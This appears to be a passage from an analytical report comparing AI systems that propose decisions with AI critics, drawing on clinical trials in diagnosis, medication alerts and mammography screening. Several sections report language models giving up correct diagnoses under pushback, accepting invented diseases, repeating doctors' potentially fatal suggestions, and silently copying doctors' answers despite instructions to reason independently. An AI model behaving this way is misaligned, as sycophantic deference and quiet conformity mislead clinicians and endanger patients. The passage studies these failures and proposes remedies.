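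The extent of under-reliance therefore depends on whether a partial response is enough to correct the error. Clinicians followed 20% of the appropriate alerts fully and 78% at least partly. In the earlier error model, the critic cuts errors from 20% to 9.1% if the person accepts 78% of correct objections, but only to 18.4% if the person accepts 20% of them. The physicians thought that 85% of the partial responses were unjustified, which suggests that the true reduction in errors was noticeably smaller than the 78% case implies. This could be one reason why the tool had no clear effect on patients even though its advice was mostly good.

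Clinicians also showed some over-reliance, following 9 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts fully and another 16 partly. They showed some judgement, rejecting 40% of these alerts compared with 22% of the appropriate ones. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the cases were independent. But they were no less likely to follow the bad alerts fully than the appropriate ones, and 42 alerts are too few for a precise comparison.

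The physicians may have been too hard on the clinicians. They were working from records, and van der Lei's study of Dutch GPs had shown how easily an outside expert can misunderstand a doctor's reasons. One Penda clinician complained in the 2025 survey of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. The physicians also approved of 92% of the responses that followed the advice fully but only 8% of those that rejected it. Clinicians rejected 26 alerts that the physicians had rated neutral or worse, yet the physicians considered only 18 rejections justified in total. A clinician can reject bad advice and still make a poor decision, but the physicians may sometimes have treated disagreement with the tool as an error.

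Appropriate advice can also take more time than it is worth. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public that the recommendations were helpful about half the time and rarely wrong. Njeri said a yellow alert about a baby's fast heartbeat led to the discovery of a heart defect. But Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, and a clinician with ten minutes for each has to choose which reasonable suggestions to act on.

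The second version of AI Consult no longer relied on clinicians to ask for help, but they still had to act on what it found. In the 2025 study, they began acting on its findings much more often only after Penda started coaching them and comparing them with their colleagues. This pressure could lead clinicians to follow bad advice, because Penda's measure of unresolved red alerts counts rightly rejecting bad advice the same as ignoring a good warning.

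However, the risk may be worth taking with advice of this quality. If clinicians had fully followed all 1,000 alerts, they would have fully followed 738 more appropriate ones and 33 more unsafe or inappropriate ones. This would have done more good than harm unless the average piece of bad advice does more than 22 times as much harm as the average piece of appropriate advice does good. The trial did not measure the harm or the good, and many of the appropriate alerts may have offered little benefit to the patient.

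## Doctor first or AI first in diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether clinicians do better to plan before or after seeing the AI's view, which none of the Nairobi studies did. The participants were 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine and 39 of them still in training. Each physician spent an hour on up to six written cases drawn from real patients. For each case, the doctor listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then chose a final diagnosis and three next steps.

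The AI was GPT-4 with a long set of instructions. In one group, 27 doctors gave it the case at the start and could use its analysis while working out their own answers. In the other, 43 doctors answered first, using textbooks and web searches but no AI. They then pasted the case and their answers into GPT-4, and revised or kept their answers.

In both groups the AI listed five diagnoses and seven next steps. It could also produce a synthesis, which showed its points of agreement with the doctor and briefly criticized each diagnosis. Doctors who had answered first saw the synthesis straight away, while the others could ask for it.

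Everett and colleagues cite Miller's ATTENDING and the critic that Langlotz and Shortliffe built from ONCOCIN as influences. But every doctor in their trial saw the AI's own diagnoses, so the trial tests whether it matters if the doctor or the AI goes first. It doesn't compare an AI that critiques with one that proposes.

### How much the order mattered

Two physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from.

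| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors without AI | 75% |
| Doctor first, AI second | 82% |
| AI first, doctor second | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's own score as 90%, which seems to be the median, 89.5%, rounded up. The average, 87%, is the right figure to compare with the other scores.

The trial had no separate group without AI. The 75% is the doctor-first group's score on its initial answers, so some of the rise to 82% may have come from taking a second look. The researchers didn't test the AI-first doctors without AI, and those doctors may have been stronger to begin with. Whole sessions of up to five doctors were assigned to one order or the other, and 15 of the 27 AI-first doctors came from a single Boston hospital, compared with 15 of the 43 doctor-first doctors.

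The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of doctor first to 7.6 points in favour of AI first, and the researchers had planned the trial to detect a gap of 10 points.

AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would most directly affect a patient. Scores for evidence were almost identical. The 8.9-point lead is the trial's strongest support for AI first, but it is weaker than it looks because the researchers tested it with a simple t-test, whereas their main analysis allowed for differences between doctors and between cases. The t-test treats four cases from one doctor as if they came from four different doctors, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

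Among the doctors who answered first, scores on the same decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases (36%) after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%). The rises were also larger on average. On a scale of four points per case, they totaled 102 points, while the falls totaled 13. The AI-first group gave no answers before seeing the AI's, so the same comparison can't be made for them.

Going second could have made the AI less useful because doctors may be reluctant to change an answer they have already written, or because the AI may have less to add after reading that answer.

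### The AI's list after reading the doctor's

The researcher who ran the sessions noticed signs of the second problem in the transcripts. The AI had instructions to analyse the case before considering anything the doctor had written, but it didn't seem to follow them.

The team took 29 doctors' answers to two of the cases and checked whether each doctor's three diagnoses appeared in the AI's list. All three appeared in 48% of the lists when the AI had received the doctor's answers, and in 3% when it had received only the case. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. The researchers thought of this check after seeing the data, and it covered only two cases. Still, if the doctors' answers had no influence and the sessions were independent, a gap this large in the diagnoses would arise by chance less than once in 5,000 repetitions.

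*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing in a larger rerun, which gave GPT-4o 67 of the trial doctors' answers, 20 times each. The share of GPT-4o's lists with at least three diagnoses in common with the doctor's rose from 8.3% to 79.4%.

This is a serious problem for a differential critic, which objects when its own plan differs from the person's. If reading the person's plan changes the critic's plan, some differences disappear, including those that would have exposed a mistake. The list in the trial also had only five places, so once the doctor's three diagnoses were on it, there was room for at most two that the doctor had not considered.

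The doctor may also become too confident, because seeing all three of their diagnoses in an apparently independent analysis is reassuring, even if the AI took them from the doctor. Of the doctors who answered first, 97% said the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence was presumably justified, since their scores improved.

### Were the doctors simply right?

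The jump from 3% to 48% can't be just two good diagnosticians agreeing on correct diagnoses, because an AI that had seen only the case would have listed those diagnoses too. But the trial can't rule out that the doctors raised possibilities the AI had overlooked, and that it accepted them on their merits.

Lopez and colleagues tested this idea on 21 configurations of eight models, using 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model analysed each case without advice, then with an expert's reasoning, then with a flawed version of that reasoning. The flawed version left out the true diagnosis and replaced the expert's next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The instructions again told the models to reach their own view.

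When given the expert's reasoning, the models included the true diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the expert's list contained the diagnosis and a model only had to copy it. When given the flawed reasoning, they included the true diagnosis less often, by an average of 5.4 points. The drop was significant in 14 of the 21 configurations and reached 29.8 points in GPT-4o.

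Even the fall doesn't quite prove copying, because a sensible colleague would treat a doctor's failure to mention a disease as slight evidence against it. The models' repetition of harmful next steps is harder to explain this way. The average model repeated 32% of the steps that physicians had rated potentially fatal, counting a step as repeated if it appeared in at least one of 20 attempts. GPT-4o repeated 78% of them, and Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11%. So the models did adopt bad suggestions along with good ones, but some did so far more than others. The trial's result may therefore be close to a worst case, if its customized GPT-4 behaved like GPT-4o.

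### When the user argues back

Lopez and colleagues distinguish this silent copying from *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what its user says even when it is wrong. With sycophancy, the doctor can at least see that the model is agreeing. An AI critic has to avoid both, because doctors will sometimes dispute its objections.

To see how models handle a dispute, the researchers had each model choose a final diagnosis and then gave it a doctor's argument for a different one. The table shows how often some of the models changed their diagnosis. "Reasoning" means letting the model work through the problem at length before it answers.

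| Model | Wrong at first, switched to the right diagnosis | Right at first, switched to a plausible wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3 80B with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

When GPT-4o switches to a doctor's view, the switch is almost no evidence that the doctor is right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely abandons a correct diagnosis, but it also ignores most good corrections. This is probably the better fault for a critic to have. A doctor can overrule a critic that wrongly keeps its answer, though this takes some time and patience, whereas a critic that wrongly switches to the doctor's answer leaves an error that nobody else is looking for.

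More recently, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,391 cases. After each model gave a diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted three times on a particular wrong one. The patient never added medical facts, so a good diagnostician would have had no reason to change the diagnosis. On average, the models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations, and in 32.1% when it was close to the right one. Some accepted diseases that the researchers had invented. Gemma 3 27B did so half the time, in one case replacing a correct diagnosis with "Vorliera syndrome".

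The two newest commercial models in the study did better. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close wrong diagnosis in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%, and they almost never accepted an invented disease. But GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about close diagnoses, mostly to something the patient hadn't suggested. Across the models, a patient who expressed doubt without naming a disease caused more changes than most patients who named one. A doctor might therefore get an AI critic to drop a correct objection just by asking "are you sure?"

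The earlier error model gives a rough idea of what happens if the critic sometimes abandons its own view and adopts the person's plan, whether or not that plan is sound. Without this behavior, and with an AI that is wrong in 10% of cases, a differential critic left 8.1% of plans flawed, compared with 10.3% for the proposing design. The critic loses that advantage once it abandons its view in about 18.5% of cases. At Claude Sonnet 5's rate of 10.7%, 9.4% of plans are flawed, and at a rate of 32.1%, 11.9% are.

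These rates are only a rough guide to how a model would respond to a doctor who states a plan once, because they come from cases where a patient insists three times. Still, they suggest that the choice of model can determine which design works better.

### Keeping the two opinions independent

The obvious remedy is to have the model answer before it sees the doctor's plan. The trial instructed the model to do this, but the doctor's answers were already in its input. Software can enforce this order by sending the model only the case, storing its answer, and then sending the doctor's plan. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's list first when a model is prone to conform.

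Some evidence suggests that the order matters to models. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Ping and colleagues in which fabricated sources made models more sycophantic if they came with the question, but less so if they came after the model had answered. Committing first is not enough, though, since GPT-4o gave up 97% of its correct diagnoses after it had chosen them. The doctor therefore needs to see the model's stored answer, not just its response to the doctor's plan. Alternatively, software can compare the two opinions, as safety nets in mammography do.

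The doctor's opinion also needs protection from the AI's influence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, physicians who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed the AI's first choice in 63% to 80% of cases where it was wrong, compared with 25% to 31% for physicians who saw the model's standard output. The AI in the Everett trial also gave a list, which may have made it more persuasive to doctors who saw its answer before forming their own view.

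The doctor and the AI can each commit to a diagnosis separately with little extra effort, since the doctor does the same work as in the doctor-first group. Some doctors already form their own view first. The German trainees interviewed in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* typically did so, then asked a model to verify or challenge it. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Such doctors would get a more useful second opinion if they left their own view out of the prompt.

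Sometimes the model has to see the plan, for example to comment on a drug dose. Lopez and colleagues tried several remedies for that situation:

- **Admitting doubt.** They added a sentence to the doctor's input saying that the doctor was not confident in the reasoning. Flawed reasoning had cut GPT-5's rate of including the true diagnosis from 75.5% to 65.1%, and this sentence closed the gap without losing the benefit of good reasoning. Telling the model that the doctor was inexperienced also worked. But neither approach reliably stopped GPT-5 from repeating potentially fatal steps.
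- **Taking a majority vote.** They ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. The share of potentially fatal steps that got through fell from 32% to 5%, and 73% of the helpful ones survived. A hospital would have to pay for 20 analyses instead of one.
- **Allowing more reasoning.** This reduced the damage from flawed input in GPT-5, from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4, but made no consistent difference in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

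A doctor could use the first remedy today by typing one sentence. Having to feign doubt to get an honest critique would be slightly odd, and the remedy may stop working as models change.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

Neither group of doctors in the Everett trial outscored the AI alone. Doctors scored 75% without the AI, 12 points below the AI's own score. The doctor-first group scored about 7 points above that 75%, and the AI-first group about 10. In an earlier trial with the same cases, doctors using an ordinary chatbot did significantly worse than the AI alone. Everett and colleagues credit their customized system for the improvement over that trial. They may be right, but their doctors were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

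The gap between AI and doctors can be much wider. Microsoft AI announced results for a system called MAI-DxO in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as a simulated panel of experts that decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order, and revises its hypotheses as the answers arrive. This is closer to real practice than the trial's written cases, which supplied all the findings at once.

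EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for doctors with reference works and 22% for doctors without them. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. Smithsonian Magazine reports an advantage outside simulations too, where a preview version of OpenAI's o1, working only from the written documentation, outperformed doctors on real emergency department records.

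It is tempting to conclude that a more accurate AI should propose and the doctor should review. The error model supports this only under certain conditions. Compare proposing with a differential critic. The designs give different results only when exactly one party is right:

```
Proposing leaves fewer errors if
(AI right, doctor wrong) * (r - a)  >  (AI wrong, doctor right) * (w - b)
```

The left side is the benefit of proposing, if doctors accept right proposals (r) more readily than right objections (a). The right side is the cost, because doctors also accept wrong proposals (w) more readily than wrong objections (b). With the invented values used earlier, r − a is 0.10 and w − b is 0.50. Proposing is then better only if cases where only the AI is right are more than five times as common as cases where only the doctor is right.

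If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, the ratio is 8.7 to one in Microsoft's complex cases, where proposing leaves 23.1% of diagnoses wrong and critiquing leaves 25.4%. In the emergency cases, the ratio is 4.5 to one and critiquing does very slightly better, leaving 23.1% wrong compared with 23.5% for proposing. If the doctor and the AI tend to miss the same diagnoses, both ratios would be higher, which would favour proposing.

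The case for having the AI propose a diagnosis therefore depends on both the AI's accuracy and doctors' resistance to correct objections. If doctors accepted correct objections as often as correct proposals, critiquing would always be at least as good as proposing, however accurate the AI became. In the Nairobi trial, clinicians fully followed only about 20% of the appropriate red alerts, which suggests that this resistance can be considerable.

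By the same calculation, the AI alone would get only 17% of the complex cases and 20% of the emergency cases wrong. This is a problem for both designs, because a doctor who rejects a larger number of right answers than wrong ones makes the result worse.

Microsoft's scores are not yet a good reason to remove the doctor. The company compared its system with individual doctors, not with the specialist teams who would normally handle such cases. The journal's cases are also unusually hard, so 36% is a poor guide to how often doctors are right in an ordinary clinic. The simulations tested diagnosis, not treatment or patient outcomes.

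Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which real patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of doctors. Neither the AI nor the doctors will have seen the other's answers, so the researchers could count how often the AI alone is right and how often the doctor alone is right.

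## Breast screening with both designs in one system

About 6 in every 1,000 women who attend breast screening in Germany turn out to have cancer, so radiologists spend most of their time on normal images. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently. If either sees something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a senior colleague to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied Vara MG, an AI system that had two jobs in this programme, one proposing and one critiquing. Their study, PRAIM, covers 461,818 women aged 50 to 69, screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023.

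### How the system worked

The AI scored every examination before a radiologist read it. It proposed a result for the least suspicious 57% by labelling them "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. The radiologist read the most suspicious 1.5% without help, and only if the radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious did the software show an alert, mark the suspicious area and prompt the radiologist to look again. This alert is a safety net in the same sense as Penda's. The AI added no label or alert to the remaining examinations, about 42%.

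The designers used a different model for each job, tuning the normal-labelling model to miss few cancers and the safety-net model to raise few false alarms. Neither model received the radiologist's opinion, unlike the chatbots that drifted towards a doctor's diagnosis.

The radiologist's first reading was less independent, because a missing label indicated a higher chance of cancer. In the group that used the AI, radiologists found 15.7 cancers per 1,000 unlabelled examinations and 0.13 per 1,000 labelled ones. Knowing that cancer is more likely can change how radiologists read. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three Swedish radiologists reread old mammograms without AI, half of them from women with cancer. They caught 81% of the cancers, compared with 61% in the original screening, but cleared only 67% of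 the healthy women, compared with 98% originally. Cancer was far rarer among the unlabelled German examinations, so any such effect was probably much smaller there.

### Detection and recall

PRAIM was observational. Two radiologists read each examination, and each chose between the AI software and the usual software. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one radiologist used the AI. In 59% of that group's examinations, only one did.

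Some radiologists used the AI software to read the images it had labelled normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They did this for practical reasons, such as the lack of a zoom function in the AI software at first. As a result, examinations labelled normal, which almost never show cancer, made up 59.4% of the AI group but 53.3% of the control group. The researchers had not expected this and had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusts for the label and for which radiologists read the images. The new analysis gives most weight to examinations that could easily have ended up in either group.

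| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer, adjusted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Its recall rate was 2.5% lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

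The detection result is more robust than the recall result. A simple calculation that adjusts only for the label gives about 6.9 cancers detected per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.6 without it. The same calculation gives about 47 recalls per 1,000 with the AI and 36 without it. The finding that the AI did not increase recalls therefore depends on also adjusting for radiologists, some of whom recall more women than others whatever software they use.

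Eisemann and colleagues also ran their analysis with a placebo in place of the AI and found a 0.8% difference in detection. Their conclusion that no bias remained is too confident, because the interval runs from −9.9% to 11.6%. One possible source of bias is that the AI group's unlabelled images were slightly more suspicious. The AI scored 3.7% of them high enough for the safety net, compared with 3.3% in the control group, and the main analysis did not adjust for this directly. Vara employed some of the researchers, which is another reason to want a randomized trial.

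### What the safety net found

In the AI group, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for the safety net. The software showed an alert in 2,233 of them. In the others, no alert was needed if the radiologist had already found the images suspicious.

| | Examinations | Examinations per cancer found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety net showed an alert | 2,233 | 10.9 |
| Radiologist changed the reading | 1,077 | 5.3 |
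| Consensus conference recalled the woman | 541 | 2.7 |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 1 |

The yield was therefore 9.1% per objection and 18.9% per accepted objection. The critic still looks like a good one, even though it is nearly always wrong by the standards of the earlier error model, because a false objection usually led only to a second look, and the conference stopped about half of the false objections that radiologists accepted. For each cancer the safety net found, 1.7 women without cancer were recalled, compared with 5.9 for all recalls in the AI group.

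Radiologists accepted 48% of the objections, while doctors usually accept a much smaller share of drug interaction warnings. The low alert rate, one in every 117 examinations, may have helped prevent alert fatigue. Radiologists also had the image in front of them and could check the marked area immediately.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". This holds only where the other radiologist also judged the images unsuspicious, since one suspicious reading is enough to send a case to the conference. The 204 cancers equal 0.8 per 1,000 women, close to the adjusted gain of 1.0 per 1,000, so the safety net could account for most of the improvement. But the interval around that gain is 0.3 to 1.7, which is also consistent with many of the 204 having been found anyway.

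No one yet knows how many of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were correct, although the study can count the false alerts they accepted.

A critic that raised cases more often found far fewer cancers per case raised. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested a different AI on 15,356 women at another German screening unit. The AI sent every case it rated high-risk to the consensus conference, even if both radiologists had cleared it. This added 861 cases to the conference and 149 recalls, and found 10 more cancers, or one for every 86 extra cases discussed. Per 1,000 women, it found slightly fewer extra cancers than PRAIM's safety net (0.65 compared with 0.78) while raising more than six times as many cases. The comparison somewhat favors PRAIM, because Lehnen and colleagues counted only cancers that both radiologists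 had missed.

The study also shows why a count of cancers can overstate a critic's value. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a type that tends to grow slowly. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, an aggressive type, and the radiologists found all four. The blind spots that the AI and the radiologists shared were small in this case, but the cancers that each found alone were not equally important.

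### Images labelled normal

Radiologists still read the images that the AI had labelled normal. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 of these 154,891 examinations to the conference and recalled 1,905 women, 20 of whom had cancer, or one for every 7,745 examinations labelled normal. The median reading time was 16 seconds for images labelled normal, 30 seconds for those with no AI opinion and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. At those speeds, a radiologist would spend about 34 hours reading images labelled normal for each cancer found among them, and about 18 minutes on safety-net alerts for each cancer found through the alerts.

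Average times were longer, at 39 seconds with the label and 67 without it. The difference does not prove that the label made radiologists faster, because images the AI labels unsuspicious are probably easier to read anyway. The software could not time readings in the control group, so there are no reading times for similar images shown without the label.

Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the labelled images, so that the AI's proposal became the decision. The number of images to read would have fallen by 56.7%. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, and detection would still have been 16.7% higher. In the AI group, the 20 cancers would have been missed, and 1,885 women without cancer would have avoided a recall.

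The 20 cancers may understate the number that radiologists could have found. In the control group, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had scored as normal. At that rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. If the label made no difference, a gap this large would still arise about 6% of the time, so it is weak evidence that the label led radiologists to overlook cancers. The AI group also sent slightly more of its labelled images to the conference (5.2% compared with 5.1%), which is evidence against this explanation because radiologists who trusted the label too much should have sent fewer.

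### Experiments with wrong labels

Experiments give more reason to worry about AI wrongly labelling a case normal. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. The AI missed a cancer in 14 of the cases. The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

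Eye-tracking showed that readers also made slightly fewer fixations per second on these images, 0.44 instead of 0.47. That change is too small to explain much by itself. The readers may have seen the same features and judged them less worrying.

If the label had influenced the German radiologists to the same degree, they would have found about 36 cancers among the labelled images without it, instead of 20. That matches the estimate from the control group, but the match may be a coincidence. The AI in the experiment was wrong in 28 of the 60 cases, and such frequent errors could make readers less trusting or more confused than they would be in practice. Still, a loss of about 16 cancers would be far smaller than the 204 found after safety-net alerts, because the AI rarely labelled a detectable cancer normal.

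False alarms did less harm in the British experiment. On 14 healthy cases that the AI marked as suspicious, the readers' median rate of correctly clearing the woman rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. Low suspicion scores may have reassured the readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the AI marked three areas on a normal mammogram but gave them suspicion scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on that mammogram without the AI, and only two did with it.

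The Swedish radiologists also responded much more to reassurance than to alarm. After seeing the AI's opinion, those doing the first and second readings changed 168 readings from suspicious to clear and only 6 the other way. About a third of the 168 were cancers. After the consensus discussions, the radiologists had missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, though they also cleared many more healthy women. A label of "normal" therefore seems to influence readers more than a mark on a suspicious area, at least when the readers are experienced and looking at many cancers.

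Showing radiologists the AI's opinion after their own reading may not protect them much from its errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* describes an experiment in Milan in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms. Filippo Pesapane's group secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. Radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it first, and changed a correct answer to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it after their own reading.

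The real difference may be even smaller, because only the second figure excludes radiologists who would have made the same mistake alone. This weakens Eisemann and colleagues' argument that withholding the AI's output until after the radiologist's reading limits over-reliance. However, the Milan radiologists saw a rating for every case, whereas the German safety net issued an alert only when its assessment differed strongly from the radiologist's, and a conference reviewed any resulting change.

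Heatmaps showing which parts of the image had influenced the AI roughly halved both rates, to 17.8% and 17.2%. Radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the third and final round, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Half the cases were malignant and there were only six readers, so the experiment is better evidence that such errors happen than of how often they would happen in screening.

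### Separating the proposal from the critique

PRAIM compared screening that used both functions with screening that used neither, so it cannot show how well either would work alone. The safety net's contribution is easier to trace than the labels' because the software recorded the radiologist's first reading, the alert and any change, whereas there is no record of how a radiologist would have read a labelled image without the label.

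The two functions also covered different images. The safety net's higher yield than the labelled images reflects where the designers used each function, and doesn't mean that critiquing is better than proposing for the same mammogram. A direct test would take the most suspicious 1.5% of images and randomly show the AI's mark either before or after the radiologist's reading.

Testing the normal label would be much harder. If the label's true effect is the difference between 20 and 36 cancers, a trial would need about 260,000 labelled examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That means screening about 460,000 women per group, as many as in the whole of PRAIM.

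### Cancers found between screenings

Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would otherwise have caused harm. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 women in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some would become invasive, but treating those that never would does harm without any benefit. Of the 204 cancers that followed safety-net alerts, 142 were invasive and 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ.

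*Interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings, would help show whether the extra detection was useful. They would also reveal cancers in scans that were labelled normal or whose alerts were rejected. Eisemann and colleagues did not include them in their 2025 paper but planned to examine them after two to three years of follow-up.

The best evidence so far comes from MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of a different AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist instead of two and highlighted suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's follow-up. ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the two-year totals as 82 interval cancers among 53,043 women screened with AI and 93 among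 52,872 screened without it.

These counts give a risk ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from about 0.65 to 1.18. The AI saved one reading of each low-risk mammogram without a large increase in interval cancers, though the trial did not establish a reduction. This is mildly reassuring about AI labels that lead radiologists to spend less effort on low-risk images, but less so about leaving those images unread, because a radiologist in MASAI still looked at every mammogram.

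## Feedback on a person's reasoning compared with a recommended answer

Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs more directly in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, by giving the same 21 people both kinds of help with the same task. All 21 understood investing, and 18 had bought exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares and trade like a single share.

Each participant managed an imaginary portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old with about ten years to invest. In each of three rounds, set two years apart, they received $10,000 to invest and chose from 31 funds. They had no AI in the first round, then used a different assistant in each of the other two, in random order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o.

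RecommendAI proposed trades by listing funds to buy or sell when the participant pressed a button. ExtendAI critiqued the participant's own plan. The participant wrote out their intended trades and their reasons, and ExtendAI returned the text with its comments added in bold. Its instructions were to point out blind spots, such as overlapping funds, but not to recommend particular funds.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
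|---|---|---|
| Average time spent | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Funds examined | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Trades made | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Countries added to the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Said it gave new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Said it was helpful | 71% | 81% |
| Confident before seeing the outcome | 86% | 67% |
| Satisfied after seeing the outcome | 43% | 67% |

RecommendAI had suggested 45% of the trades that participants made with it. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the participant's written plan. These figures don't show that RecommendAI had twice the influence, because participants might have made some of the suggested trades anyway, and RecommendAI didn't record what they had intended.

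The task had no right answer, so the researchers measured how well participants spread their risk. Portfolios became slightly more balanced across countries with ExtendAI and across industries with RecommendAI. Reicherts and colleagues conclude that ExtendAI led to slightly better outcomes, but the evidence is very weak. Even the gap in balance across countries would arise by chance about a third of the time if each person's results with the two assistants were independent. The experiment also can't show that either assistant improved the portfolios, because nobody did the later rounds without AI.

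### Insight and ownership

Participants tended to get new ideas from RecommendAI, while ExtendAI helped them think through the ideas they already had. ExtendAI was most useful to people whose plans were still rough. Those with detailed plans often dismissed its comments or read them as approval. One said, "I was kind of looking for sentences confirming my strategy." Any AI that waits for a finished plan before critiquing it faces this problem.

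Some participants found ExtendAI's feedback too positive or too general, and one wanted to know what to do instead. A critic can suggest an alternative, as the senior physician did in Gertner's gunshot case, but the researchers had told ExtendAI to avoid this. The experiment therefore varied how specific the advice was as well as whether the AI proposed or critiqued, and a more specific critic might have seemed more insightful.

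The researchers give two possible reasons for the drop from 86% confident to 43% satisfied with RecommendAI. Participants may have over-relied on it, or they may have felt less ownership of their decisions and blamed the AI when the outcome was poor. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) repeats the ownership explanation but draws on the same experiment.

Some interviews support this explanation. One participant said of RecommendAI, "I gave the AI assistant more freedom than I usually would have." But participants also rated how much each decision was their own, and the researchers did not report a meaningful difference in that rating. Satisfaction is also a poor measure of the advice, because it depended on two years of invented prices, while the advice from both assistants was meant to promote long-term diversification.

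### A summary, with and without a recommendation

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested AI support for much faster decisions. Thirty-five surgeons, physicians and other providers from six US hospital systems worked through 12 cases based on real injured children. An audio recording described each case in about 90 seconds, and providers had until 30 seconds after it ended to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery.

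Each provider had three cases without AI, three with an AI summary, and six with a summary and recommendations. The summary showed the child's vital signs and injuries as the voice reported them, and highlighted abnormal values. Recommendations appeared after the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and planned for each provider to receive nine correct recommendations and three wrong ones.

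Unlike a proposal, a summary contains no plan to accept or reject, and unlike a critique, it doesn't depend on the person's plan. In the earlier error model, a summary can help only by lowering *h*, the share of the person's own plans that are flawed. It can't make a false objection, but it can leave out something important or draw attention to the wrong detail. The summary in this experiment didn't show which findings were still missing. Providers worried less about errors in the summary than in the recommendations, so they may have checked it less carefully.

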